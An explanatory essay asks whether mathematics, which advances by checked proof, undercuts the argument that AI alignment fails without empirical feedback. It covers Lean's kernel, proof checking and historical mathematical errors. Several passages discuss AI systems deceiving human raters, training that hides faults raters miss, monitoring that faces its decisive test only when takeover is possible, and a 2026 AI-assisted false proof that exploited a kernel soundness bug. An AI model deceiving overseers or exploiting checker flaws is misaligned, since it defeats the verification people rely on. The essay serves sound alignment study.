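# Mathematics, proof and the argument that alignment cannot be solved without empirical feedback

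## What is the argument from missing feedback, and how does mathematics count against it?

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from systems that are more capable. When a chatbot misreads a request, its developers can see the bad answer and adjust the training. A system that outperforms people at science, planning and persuasion could produce answers that nobody can judge, or act before anybody can stop it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. For the extreme case of an artificial superintelligence, the book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* define the task as getting useful work out of the system, reliably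 and without catastrophe.

People usually learn to build things by trial and error, which relies on empirical feedback, meaning the correction of an idea by observing the thing it is about or experimenting on it. For example, engineers load a beam until it cracks, and doctors compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. According to the argument from missing feedback, human researchers will fail at alignment because they cannot learn by trial and error on the systems that matter.

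Mathematics looks like a counterexample to any general claim of that kind. Mathematicians have built up reliable knowledge for more than two thousand years, largely by proof rather than by observation or experiment. They relied on a verifier, meaning any procedure, human or mechanical, that tells correct answers from incorrect ones more reliably or with less effort than anyone can produce the answers. A chess program that recognises checkmate is a verifier for the question of who has won. For an engineered system, a verifier also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. A sorting program's one-line specification is that the output holds the same items as the input, in ascending order. Nobody has written a comparable specification for an AI system that does what people intend.

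### The argument in four steps

1. Humans did not evolve under any pressure to be good at alignment research.
2. They did not evolve to do physics, medicine or rocketry either, but their general intelligence succeeded in those fields because experience kept correcting their mistakes.
3. Researchers who try to align a system more capable than themselves will not get that correction in time.
4. So general intelligence may not be enough for alignment, whatever it has achieved elsewhere.

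The argument removes a reason for confidence (people have always worked things out before), but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky makes this explicit in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He writes that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The solutions may be simple, but he worries that nobody will find out which ones work before they have to rely on them.

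The argument also depends little on the remark about evolution, which is equally true of fields where people did well. Soares has pointed out that humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He meant this as a warning about how far an AI's abilities might extend beyond its training, but it is just as good a reason to expect general intelligence to cope with unfamiliar subjects. The argument depends mainly on whether experience made the difference in those subjects, and on whether alignment really has to be solved without it.

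The evidence that experience made the difference is partly historical. Chemists before the seventeenth century and physicians until roughly the twentieth argued a lot and settled little. A founder with a persuasive system would attract followers, who filled in details and defended them against rival schools, and the dispute would continue after everyone involved had died. Much of philosophy and macroeconomics arguably still works this way. Part of high-energy physics perhaps does too, now that new experiments are very hard to do, which suggests that mathematical talent doesn't make up for a lack of data. Technology also often came before theory. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot didn't begin to explain the limits of such engines until the nineteenth century.

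People can be very slow to reason from premises they already have. Any farmer could have observed that offspring resemble their parents, and that some animals leave more offspring than others, partly because of inherited traits. Natural selection more or less follows from these observations, but nobody worked it out properly until Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace.

There are two general reasons to expect reasoning without feedback to go badly. First, the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length. If, for illustration, a reasoner has ten plausible moves at each step, a chain of twenty steps can take 10^20 forms, far too many to examine. Second, errors compound. If each step has, say, a 0.95 probability of being sound, independently of the rest, the probability that a chain of fifty steps is sound throughout is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. A reasoner who never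 checks the chain against anything outside it will not notice the error and will keep building on it. Scarce data make this worse because many theories then fit equally well, and a field can spend centuries moving from one to another.

This history is a reason to look for more experiments. Researchers can deliberately produce deception and other misbehaviour in models too weak to do harm, measure it, and see how it changes as models grow. Pessimism is justified only if what they learn doesn't carry over to stronger systems and nobody can contain a strong system long enough to study it.

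### Why the correction might come too late

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts from ordinary engineering practice, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong, and repeat. Wentworth reasons that if this loop works for alignment, humanity probably survives, so the cases worth studying are those where it fails. Two such cases were already familiar by then. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or a system might behave well in order to deceive its overseers. Wentworth thought other failures were more robust than these.

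One of Wentworth's points is that people train systems in ways that hide problems instead of fixing them. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off. Wentworth sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours whatever they rate highly. He grants that the method fixes some real faults, but it also favours faults that raters systematically miss. His verdict that it is "uniquely terrible" is much stronger than this mechanism alone can support, because the harm depends on how many faults raters miss and how serious they are.

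Another failure is not knowing what to look for. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as promised, but nobody thinks to ask whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb. Testing how well it generates power, however thoroughly, will not reveal that danger. His historical example is leaded petrol. Engines ran more smoothly on it, and a laboratory test could not have revealed harms that appeared only after decades of large-scale use.

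Wentworth takes the deepest of the failures he describes from Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different kinds of persuasion and keep what works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the society he wants cannot do the same, because no quick measurement shows success. People know roughly what they want in most engineering, but Wentworth argues that working that out is a central part of the alignment problem.

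Yudkowsky's case rests more heavily on the stakes. He writes in the MIRI list that people can learn a lot from weak systems, but must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of capability, because a failure there kills everyone who might have learned from it. He also argues that reality "hits back" at a model's false beliefs during training, since they lead to false predictions, which raise its measured error, and training then corrects them. Training doesn't correct a goal that matches the intended one on every test case but differs elsewhere. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but the humans it produced, who were intelligent enough to reach the Moon, also invented contraception.

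That passage describes how training corrects a machine rather than how experience corrects researchers, which is the subject of the argument from missing feedback. The two are closely related, because if a system with the wrong goal passes every test, the training process has nothing to adjust and the researchers have nothing to learn from. Yudkowsky argues that human ratings do not solve this problem, because a capable system could also earn high ratings by deceiving the raters.

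In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that people will get only one critical try at alignment, but denies that they can learn nothing about it beforehand. They can experiment on toy models of alignment failures, and they have standards for understanding a model's internals that they cannot yet meet. He accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two claims. Yudkowsky's written position does allow for earlier learning, so the disagreement is about how much of it will transfer to the critical try. Christiano also concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it. He grants, too, that some of the largest questions will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

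The dispute over transfer has continued in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a forum discussion that quotes a passage from the book's supplement. In the passage, someone proposes making a co-worker named Bob dictator of a country. Testing him first as mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because Bob would know that the townspeople could still throw him out. An alignment researcher in the discussion answers that there will be many Bobs, in jobs of steadily growing responsibility, and he thinks it unlikely that they would all seem perfectly helpful until the last promotion. He expects visible failures that grow in size. Another participant replies that however much people improve their monitoring along the way, the decisive test of it comes only when a system could actually take over.

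In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, using the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Its engineers had foreseen trouble and built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. A means of correction helps only if the fault doesn't disable it. The example shows how a sensible precaution can fail, but not how often this happens, and the lander had worked for six years before the engineers lost contact.

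The third step of the argument is therefore still true, with a qualification. Researchers will get some empirical feedback, probably a lot, but none from the exact situation in which they most need to be right.

### Mathematicians in a locked building

The history of stalled fields given above does not include mathematics, which does not fit among them. Mathematics is a far larger exception than the one people more often cite, Einstein's general relativity. Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, gives the simplest version of the example in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). If you lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, and give them no new data, they will still come out with more and better mathematics than they took in, and the gains will last.

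AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and other board games, did something similar. It improved by playing against itself, which it could do because it contained a simulator of the game that detected checkmate infallibly. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks formal proofs, can serve the same purpose. But Byrnes stresses that people built all of modern mathematics before they had proof assistants. He attributes this to what he calls discernment, which means judging ideas by their plausibility, coherence and fit with existing knowledge.

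He breaks progress into three ingredients: generating variations, selecting the better ones, and accumulating those so that new variations start from them. Biological evolution has all three, with selection happening through survival. So does science, where people generate ideas, discard those that fail, and teach the rest to their successors. The quarrelling schools of early medicine generated plenty of ideas and preserved them loyally, but did too little to select the better ones. Experiment usually provides that selection, though the locked-in mathematicians show that something else can.

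Selection makes a long argument much more likely to be sound, even without empirical feedback. In the earlier arithmetic, if mathematicians catch nine out of every ten faulty steps before building on them, the chance that a step is wrong falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the chance that all fifty steps are sound rises from about 8 per cent to about 78 per cent. The enormous number of possible arguments remains a difficulty, because mathematicians can have a procedure for recognising a correct proof without knowing where to search for one.

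Byrnes used the example to discuss how AI systems might go on learning without human help, not to reassure readers about alignment, and he ends up mostly pessimistic. He also imagines a cynical listener objecting that formal mathematics has a perfect external check, while moral philosophy, economics, military strategy, law and AI safety do not. The listener adds that these look very much like the fields that have made no progress in fifty years. Byrnes replies that the objection has some truth in it but is greatly overstated.

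### Three readings of the feedback premise

Whether mathematics damages the argument depends on what its second step means. If it means that nobody ever makes progress without empirical feedback, it is false, and one counterexample is enough to show this. But hardly anyone needs a claim that strong, and a pessimist can drop it without weakening the argument much.

A more defensible claim is that progress without feedback is rare. A single success is weak evidence against this claim. If twenty fields lacked good data and one of them flourished, then one in twenty is a reasonable first estimate of the next such field's chance of success, and those are poor odds for alignment. An optimist would have to show that alignment is more like mathematics than like medieval medicine. It isn't enough that alignment and mathematics both attract people who are good at mathematics. High-energy physics attracts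 them too, and it seems to have struggled where new data is scarce.

Mathematics is an exception to the base rate, and the obvious explanation is that mathematicians can tell a correct proof from an incorrect one. This suggests a third reading, on which people make progress only where experience or some other check sorts their good ideas from their bad ones. Mathematics is then evidence for the premise rather than an exception to it, since it has a check and advances, while the stalled fields had neither experiments nor a substitute for them. This reading fits the record best of the three. It also makes the pessimist's case harder to establish, because the pessimist has to show both that experiments on the decisive systems will come too late and that researchers have no other reliable way to recognise a correct solution.

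Not all the reasons for pessimism bear on that second task. Yudkowsky's point about having a single critical try concerns a shortage of experiments. He thinks that with unlimited retries people would learn within a hundred years which ideas work, presumably because a failure that ended the world would be obvious. The problems in Wentworth's essay mostly come from lacking a verifier, so extra attempts would help less. The executive can run his incentive scheme every year and see a cleaner dashboard each time without learning whether the scheme worked. Someone advising Bob can repeat the advice to a thousand voters without discovering whether it served any of them well.

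Alignment researchers disagree about whether humans can reliably check alignment work. Christiano holds that checking research is much easier than producing it in almost every domain, and he expects this to be true of alignment research done by AI systems. Yudkowsky had already argued that any plan whose effects humans could fully check would be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches a stranger prepare gunpowder and has two AI advisers. One tells him that the powder will explode, the other that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to judge between them, even if they debate. The only experiment he can run is to mix an unknown substance in his own yard, on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. With a formal proof, he could instead check each line against fixed rules without trusting whoever wrote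 it.

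## How does a proof do the work of an experiment?

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by an inference rule. An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof, for example that every whole number has another one directly after it. An inference rule is a fixed pattern for adding new statements to the list. One of the oldest allows anyone who has written "P" and "if P, then Q" to write "Q". A person can apply this rule by checking that the same P occurs in both places, without knowing what P means, so a program can apply it too.

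### Checking a short proof

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to twice some whole number. Someone could test it by experiment, starting with 6 + 10 = 16, but after a million successes there would still be infinitely many untested pairs. Long runs of success can also mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A proof covers every pair of even numbers in eight lines:

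1. a is even. (Assumption.)
2. b is even. (Assumption.)
3. There is a whole number m with a = 2m. (Line 1 and the definition of "even".)
4. There is a whole number n with b = 2n. (Line 2 and the same definition.)
5. a + b = 2m + 2n. (Substitute lines 3 and 4.)
6. 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). (The distributive law of arithmetic.)
7. a + b = 2(m + n). (Lines 5 and 6.)
8. a + b is even. (Line 7 and the definition, since m + n is a whole number.)

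To check line 5, a reader needs only to substitute for a and b using lines 3 and 4 and compare the result with what the author wrote. Suppose the author had mistakenly written 2(m × n) at line 6. A reader could refute this with a = 6 and b = 10, which make m = 3 and n = 5, because the formula then gives 30 instead of 16. But the reader can reject the line without a counterexample, because it doesn't follow from the distributive law.

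Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, proves the same theorem. With new names and a slightly different layout, the proof looks like this:

```lean
def IsEven (k : Nat) := ∃ j, k = 2 * j

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) :
    IsEven a → IsEven b → IsEven (a + b) :=
  fun ⟨m, hm⟩ ⟨n, hn⟩ =>
    ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines "even". `Nat` stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and ∃ means "there exists". The theorem then states that if a and b are even, a + b is even too; the arrows mean "implies". The line starting with `fun` unpacks each assumption into a number and an equation, which gives lines 3 and 4 of the proof in words. The final line gives m + n as the number whose double is a + b. The proof of this uses `rw`, short for "rewrite", to substitute the two equations and apply the distributive law, here named `Nat.mul_add`. Lean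 reports an error if `m + n` is replaced with `m * n`.

### Why users need to trust only a small program

The `rw` command is a program that works out the detailed steps for the author. Lean has many such programs, some of them complicated, and any of them could contain mistakes. Users can mostly ignore this because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. *What is the kernel?* explains that Lean translates everything the user writes into a minimal logical language, and the kernel checks the result against the basic rules. If a bug in `rw` produces an invalid step, the kernel should reject it.

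Computer scientists call this design the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's version, which says that a proof may fill several megabytes while the program that verifies it stays small, and that anyone who doubts the result can run a different checker.

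People have written several such checkers for Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, taking 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. The work also uncovered a soundness bug, which is the worst kind a kernel can have because it can let the kernel accept a false claim. Lean (2026) now hosts a public collection of independent kernels that anyone can add to, because a disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone. Users still have to trust some code and rules, but the designers aim to keep these small enough for people to inspect (*The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*).

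### Why checking is easier than finding

The kernel checks each line by comparing it with whatever the line cites, so a proof with ten times as many lines takes roughly ten times as long to check. Proofs also cite earlier theorems by name, so the kernel doesn't have to recheck the distributive law each time a proof uses it.

The proportion is only rough, because some short lines take a lot of calculation to check. Lean can prove that 2 + 3 = 5 by evaluating both sides, but a line about the product of two enormous numbers might be almost as short and take much longer. Formal proofs are also longer than textbook proofs, which skip steps a trained reader can supply. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) takes a one-paragraph textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it exactly. The Lean version came to 140 lines, although Mathlib already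 contained the result and a single citation would have been enough.

Finding a proof has no comparable limit. A computer that tried a billion chains a second would need more than 3,000 years to get through the 10^20 twenty-step chains of the earlier illustration, but checking one chain takes only twenty steps. Clever methods shorten the search enormously in practice, but they can't put a general limit on it. A computer can list all possible proofs in order of length and stop when it reaches one that proves the desired statement. If no such proof exists, it never stops. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every logical statement, whether it has a proof. This means no program can always calculate in advance how far to search, because searching that far would settle whether a proof exists.

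When a proof is written in ordinary prose, it is much less clear that checking it is easier than finding it. Kontorovich, a number theorist, warns that verifying a research paper at the frontier may not be much easier than writing it, since the reader must reconstruct what the author left out. Formalisation, the translation of an informal idea, statement or proof into a formal language, still requires a person or program to do that work once, but everyone else can then check the result with little effort.

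### How a check stops errors from compounding

Suppose an argument has 300 steps and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that the whole argument is right is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Then suppose a sound checker examines each step as soon as the author writes it, and the author redoes any step that fails. Each step takes 1/0.99 attempts on average, so the author needs about 303 attempts to complete all 300 steps, and the finished argument is always right.

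The saving depends on whether the checker can identify the faulty step. If it could only mark the finished argument right or wrong, the author would have to start again after each failure. On average, that would take about 20 complete arguments, or more than 6,000 steps.

A checker that misses one faulty step in 100 is still very useful. Out of every 10,000 attempts at a step, 9,900 are right, the checker catches 99 faulty ones, and one faulty step gets through. So one in every 9,901 accepted steps is wrong, and the chance that 300 accepted steps are all right is (9,900/9,901)^300, or about 97 per cent. Over longer chains, however, even this low rate of error becomes serious:

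| Steps in the argument | Right with no checker | Right if the checker misses 1 fault in 100 | Right if the checker misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 97% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 100% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 36% | 100% |

Mathematicians build theorems on other theorems, so the chains that matter to them run through many people's work and can be very long.

These figures assume that errors are independent. Every attempt has the same 99 per cent chance of being right, whatever happened at other steps or on earlier attempts, and every faulty step has the same 1 per cent chance of getting past the checker. Real mistakes are less independent than this. An author who misunderstands a definition may make the same error on every attempt, in which case a sound checker will reject the error but won't help her finish the proof. A checker with a gap in its code will miss the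 same kind of fault every time.

The calculation also assumes that the author is trying to write correct steps towards a true conclusion. A checker that works well on honest mistakes can still fail against someone who wants to "prove" a false statement, because that person can keep submitting a bad step until it passes. If the checker misses one fault in 100 at random, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred submissions will pass.

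This happened to Lean in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is about repeatedly changing a positive whole number, halving it if it is even and tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that every starting number eventually leads to 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Lean's developers traced it to a missing check in the official kernel. According to the notes to version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), the bug allowed a malicious program to get any statement accepted as a theorem, true or false.

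The disproof had also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. The developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, attributes this to an unrelated bug. The false proof contained an expression that the official kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. If two checkers each missed 1 per cent of faults independently, both would miss only one in 10,000, but that figure doesn't apply when a person or an AI system has built a proof to get past both. Carneiro's checker had the same bug as the official kernel because he had copied that part of its design.

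The developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the report, and nanoda's maintainers had fixed theirs the week before. The episode shows that a proof checker can fail, but also how little code its users have to trust. They could identify the missing check, add it, and rerun every old proof.

### What makes the result reliable to strangers

A good experiment can settle a dispute because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the experimenter is. Formal proof has the same advantage, partly because each step can be checked on its own. Someone who rejects a proof has to point to a line and name the rule it breaks, which narrows the disagreement to a particular step. Disputes in early medicine could rarely be narrowed this way.

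Strangers can also repeat the check without the author's laboratory or cooperation. They need only the file and a kernel, and a correct kernel gives the same result every time. Experiments are usually harder to repeat because samples differ, instruments drift, and an unwelcome result may be due to chance.

The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. In May 2025 Kontorovich tried AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, on a fact about the Riemann zeta function that a specialist would call immediate. AlphaProof produced a long proof that even an expert could barely follow. He accepted it anyway because it had passed Lean's check, and went on to his next problem. If a colleague had given him a prose proof that was just as hard to follow, he would have had to study it or take the colleague's word.

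Guarding against deliberate deception takes more care, because Lean lets authors extend its notation and run their own programs while it builds a proof. A malicious author could change what a theorem appears to mean or tamper with the reader's computer. Lean's reference manual therefore sets out a stricter procedure for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment. It then replays the proof outside that environment through one or more kernels and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. The user still has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator works, that the isolation works, that no bug or combination of bugs lets an invalid proof pass every checker used, and that nobody made a mistake in writing the statement. The false Collatz disproof exploited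 a weakness in the checkers, and comparator would not have stopped it.

Finally, a valid proof stays valid whatever is discovered later, whereas new measurements can overturn a physical theory. Mathematicians can therefore build long chains of results on old theorems without going back to the evidence for them. Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He wouldn't rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one before building on any of them. He would gladly use a system that wrote ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he could read the formal statements well enough to know what they meant. The comparison exaggerates a little, since mathematicians already build on published work that contains some errors, but he is right that they judge human papers by signs of reliability that masses of papers from one machine would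 lack.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that its conclusion follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms are true of anything. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But someone who travels from the North Pole to the equator, follows it a quarter of the way round the Earth, and returns to the pole has made a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Euclid's proof is still valid, but the surface of a globe doesn't satisfy his axioms. People need observation to find out whether the space around them does.

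A set of axioms might even contradict itself, in which case every statement follows from it and a perfect kernel would accept them all. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, apply to any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and that a program can list. Gödel showed that some arithmetical statement can be neither proved nor disproved from such axioms, and that nobody can prove the axioms consistent using only those axioms. So a proof of Lean's consistency has to assume something beyond Lean's own logic. Carneiro had earlier proved an older version of Lean consistent, assuming that standard set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent.

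Gödel's theorems don't limit the checking of proofs or cast doubt on any proof that a sound kernel has accepted. They also don't show that any particular practical question, such as whether a given program sorts its input correctly, can't be settled by proof. Anyone who cites them to argue that AI systems could never have proved properties would have to show that the property in question is unprovable.

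A more ordinary source of trouble is the definitions. Suppose someone had defined "even" as "twice some fraction" instead of "twice some whole number". Then every number would be even, including 3, which is twice 1.5. The eight-line proof would still work with the corresponding change, and a kernel would accept it, but it wouldn't be about even numbers. Lean's manual accordingly separates whether a theorem has a valid proof, which is all the kernel checks, from what the theorem's statement means.

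When a problem is simple, a correct answer to the wrong question can look absurd. Kontorovich reprints an imaginary conversation that the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote around 2000. A mathematician asks whether every large enough set of a certain kind contains three evenly spaced numbers, a, a + d and a + 2d. The computer replies that it does, and suggests setting d = 0, which makes all three numbers the same. Similarly, a contest problem might ask which whole numbers have some property. If the formal version asks only for a set S equal to "all whole numbers with the property", a solver can give that description as S, and the proof is trivial. People notice these mistakes because they already know what they meant, but they could easily miss one in a definition several pages long. A faulty specification of a program can go wrong in the same way.

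A proof also doesn't show that its theorem matters. Lean could verify sums like 2 + 3 = 5 for ever, and each result would be valid and permanent but uninteresting. Mathematicians rely on discernment to choose definitions and problems. Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that people who spend a long time thinking about mathematics get better at telling which ideas are plausible and important, even without an external standard to check their judgements against.

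## How much of mathematical progress has rested on proof alone?

Proof assistants account for very little of the historical progress in mathematics. Automath, de Bruijn's early language for machine-checkable proofs, dates only from 1968, and most published proofs still exist only in prose. Earlier progress might be partly due to computed examples, physics and practical applications, in which case mathematicians did have empirical feedback. Their proofs may also have been much less reliable than outsiders suppose.

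### Experiments with numbers

Mathematicians often work out many cases before they try to prove anything. Carl Friedrich Gauss counted the primes up to three million and saw how quickly they thin out, about a century before anyone proved the pattern. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematical Experiments*, Asvin G. (2025) builds on examples like this one a philosophy of mathematics in which mathematicians explain patterns in computations much as physicists explain patterns in measurements. The essay quotes Vladimir Arnold's remark that mathematics is the part of physics "where experiments are cheap".

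Testing a conjecture about numbers by calculating gives empirical feedback, because the calculation checks the conjecture against actual numbers. But Asvin G. also counts following a chain of logical inference as an experiment, which goes too far. If careful reasoning were a kind of observation, nobody could reason without feedback, and the argument that a problem can't be solved because feedback is missing would be wrong in every field.

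The Mertens conjecture suggests that mathematicians would sometimes have gone badly wrong if they had computed cases and never proved anything. It concerns the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit x, leaving out those, such as 4, 8 and 9, that are divisible by a square greater than 1. Each remaining number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. According to the conjecture, the sum of these scores, ignoring its sign, is always smaller than the square root of x once x is greater than 1. When x is 10, the numbers 1, 6 and 10 score +1 (1 has no prime factors, and zero is even), while 2, 3, 5 and 7 score −1. The sum is −1, which, ignoring its sign, is well below the square root of 10, about 3.16.

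Franz Mertens published a table up to 10,000 in 1897 and judged the conjecture "very probable". Robert von Sterneck calculated further, with scattered values up to 5 million, and proposed as an extremely probable law a stricter limit of half the square root for every x above 200. That stricter limit fails a little above 7.7 billion. Henri Cohen and François Dress calculated every total up to 7.8 billion and found no violation of Mertens's own limit, and later calculations extended the range to 10^14. *The Mertens conjecture* (te Riele, 2015) reports that for x between 200 and 10^14 the total divided by the square root stays between −0.525 and 0.571. Those figures give little reason to suspect that the ratio ever reaches 1.

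But in 1985 Odlyzko and te Riele proved in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* that the ratio does break the limit, rising above 1.06 for arbitrarily large values of x and also falling below −1.009. They didn't find a particular x that breaks it, and they suspected that there is none below 10^20, or perhaps even 10^30. Thirty years later, te Riele could guarantee only that a violation occurs before a certain number with more than 10^32 digits, and no table could have settled the question.

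The numerical evidence misled Mertens and von Sterneck, but most experts had stopped finding it persuasive long before 1985. In 1942 Albert Ingham studied the conjecture's consequences. If it were true, the ratio would behave like a sum of infinitely many waves, with frequencies given by the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero). The heights of the waves add up to infinity, so the ratio could become arbitrarily large if enough of them peaked together. Only some unexplained arithmetical relation among the frequencies could prevent this, and nobody could think of a reason for one to exist. Odlyzko and te Riele later used a computer to find a place where 70 of the most important waves nearly line up.

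So experts had better reason to trust theory than several billion successful tests, and they were right. The episode counts against the idea that mathematics is really an experimental science and proof only tidies up the results. Odlyzko and te Riele needed a great deal of calculation, including computing 2,000 zeros to about 100 significant digits, but they used it inside a proof. The older tables were also less reliable than they seemed. When Gerhard Neubauer rechecked von Sterneck's work about fifty years later, he found that 9 of the 16 largest values were wrong.

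### Counterexamples without observations

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, thought mathematicians learn from failure in a way that resembles science but doesn't depend on the senses. He called mathematics "quasi-empirical". His *Proofs and Refutations*, which appeared as articles in 1963 and 1964 and as a book in 1976, is a dialogue between a teacher and his pupils about Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. This is true of a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), a pyramid and a prism.

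In Lakatos's dialogue, a teacher offers a proof that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equals 2. A pupil suggests a cube with a smaller cubical hole inside it. This has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the answer is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another solid, shaped like a square picture frame, gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some pupils reply that these solids are not really polyhedra and change the definition to exclude them. Others go back through the proof, find the step that fails for the picture frame, and add the condition it needs to the theorem. Lakatos prefers the second response because it improves the theorem and explains why it holds.

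Lakatos's footnotes follow the real history, in which nineteenth-century mathematicians did much the same thing. They didn't have to look at an actual picture frame, so the example fits the mathematicians whom Steven Byrnes imagined locked in a building with pens and paper. But the nineteenth-century mathematicians were not simply deducing consequences from fixed premises, because the meaning of "polyhedron" was still open when they began, and a proof assistant could not have settled what it should be. Lakatos shows that a proof can help its readers find the error in it, because it divides the claim into steps that can each be tested against counterexamples. It is harder to judge from his book whether this is typical of mathematics, since he chose a subject whose central concept was unusually unsettled. The theorem has held since mathematicians stated its conditions properly.

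### What physics and applications contribute

John von Neumann, who had worked in pure mathematics, quantum theory and computing, wrote in *The Mathematician* (1947) that mathematical ideas originate in experience, although the connection is often long and obscure. He thought mathematicians then pursue these ideas for mainly aesthetic reasons. He warned that a subject that moves too far from its empirical source is in danger of "degeneration", splitting into insignificant branches and piling up details. The only remedy he knew was to reintroduce more or less directly empirical ideas.

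Von Neumann was worried about triviality rather than error. A degenerate branch of mathematics could consist entirely of true theorems with correct proofs. If the mathematicians stayed in their building for a century instead of a month, he would presumably expect them to emerge with many valid results that interested nobody else. That would be a problem for any field with a practical purpose, but it differs from the failure of the old medical schools, whose members couldn't tell which of them was right.

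Von Neumann gave no example of a subject that had degenerated, saying that the details would be too technical, but he did give two examples of the opposite. Mathematicians conceived differential geometry and group theory as abstract disciplines and nearly always studied them in that spirit, yet both turned out to be very useful in physics, one after a decade and the other after a century. Physicists couldn't have corrected the work during those years because they weren't yet using it. He allowed that a field could remain sound if its neighbours had closer links with experience, or if the people in it had exceptionally good taste, so his warning is too loose for these two cases to refute. The cases do show that mathematicians can develop a subject for a long time without practical feedback and still produce something useful.

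Calculus is a better case for the importance of applications. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed it in the seventeenth century, but mathematicians needed roughly two hundred years to give it foundations that would satisfy a modern reader. In the meantime they used methods that nobody could fully justify. They had good reason to trust these methods because the answers agreed with one another and with the motions of the planets, so physics provided some of the assurance that proof provides elsewhere in mathematics.

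### Errors that survived for years

The second challenge to the counterexample is that a published proof is often only an argument that a few readers found convincing. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. He mainly relied on swapping two colours, say red and green, throughout a connected chain of red and green countries. This leaves the map correctly coloured, and a well-chosen swap can free a colour for a country that had none available. For a country with five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, and he assumed that he could make both. In 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which each swap was fine by itself, but the two together gave neighbouring countries the same colour.

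Heawood had refuted a proof that mathematicians had accepted for eleven years, but the theorem Kempe had tried to prove was true. Heawood used the sound part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken developed Kempe's swaps much further in their computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976.

The Italian school of algebraic geometry went wrong on a larger scale. Algebraic geometers study the curves and surfaces that polynomial equations describe. From the late nineteenth century, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and others in Italy made the subject one of the most admired in mathematics. They relied heavily on geometric intuition, and the standard of proof fell as the subject grew, especially in the later work of Francesco Severi. Some surfaces have nodes, which are points where the surface pinches together like two cones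 meeting at their tips. In 1946 Severi claimed to have proved that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, but in 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65.

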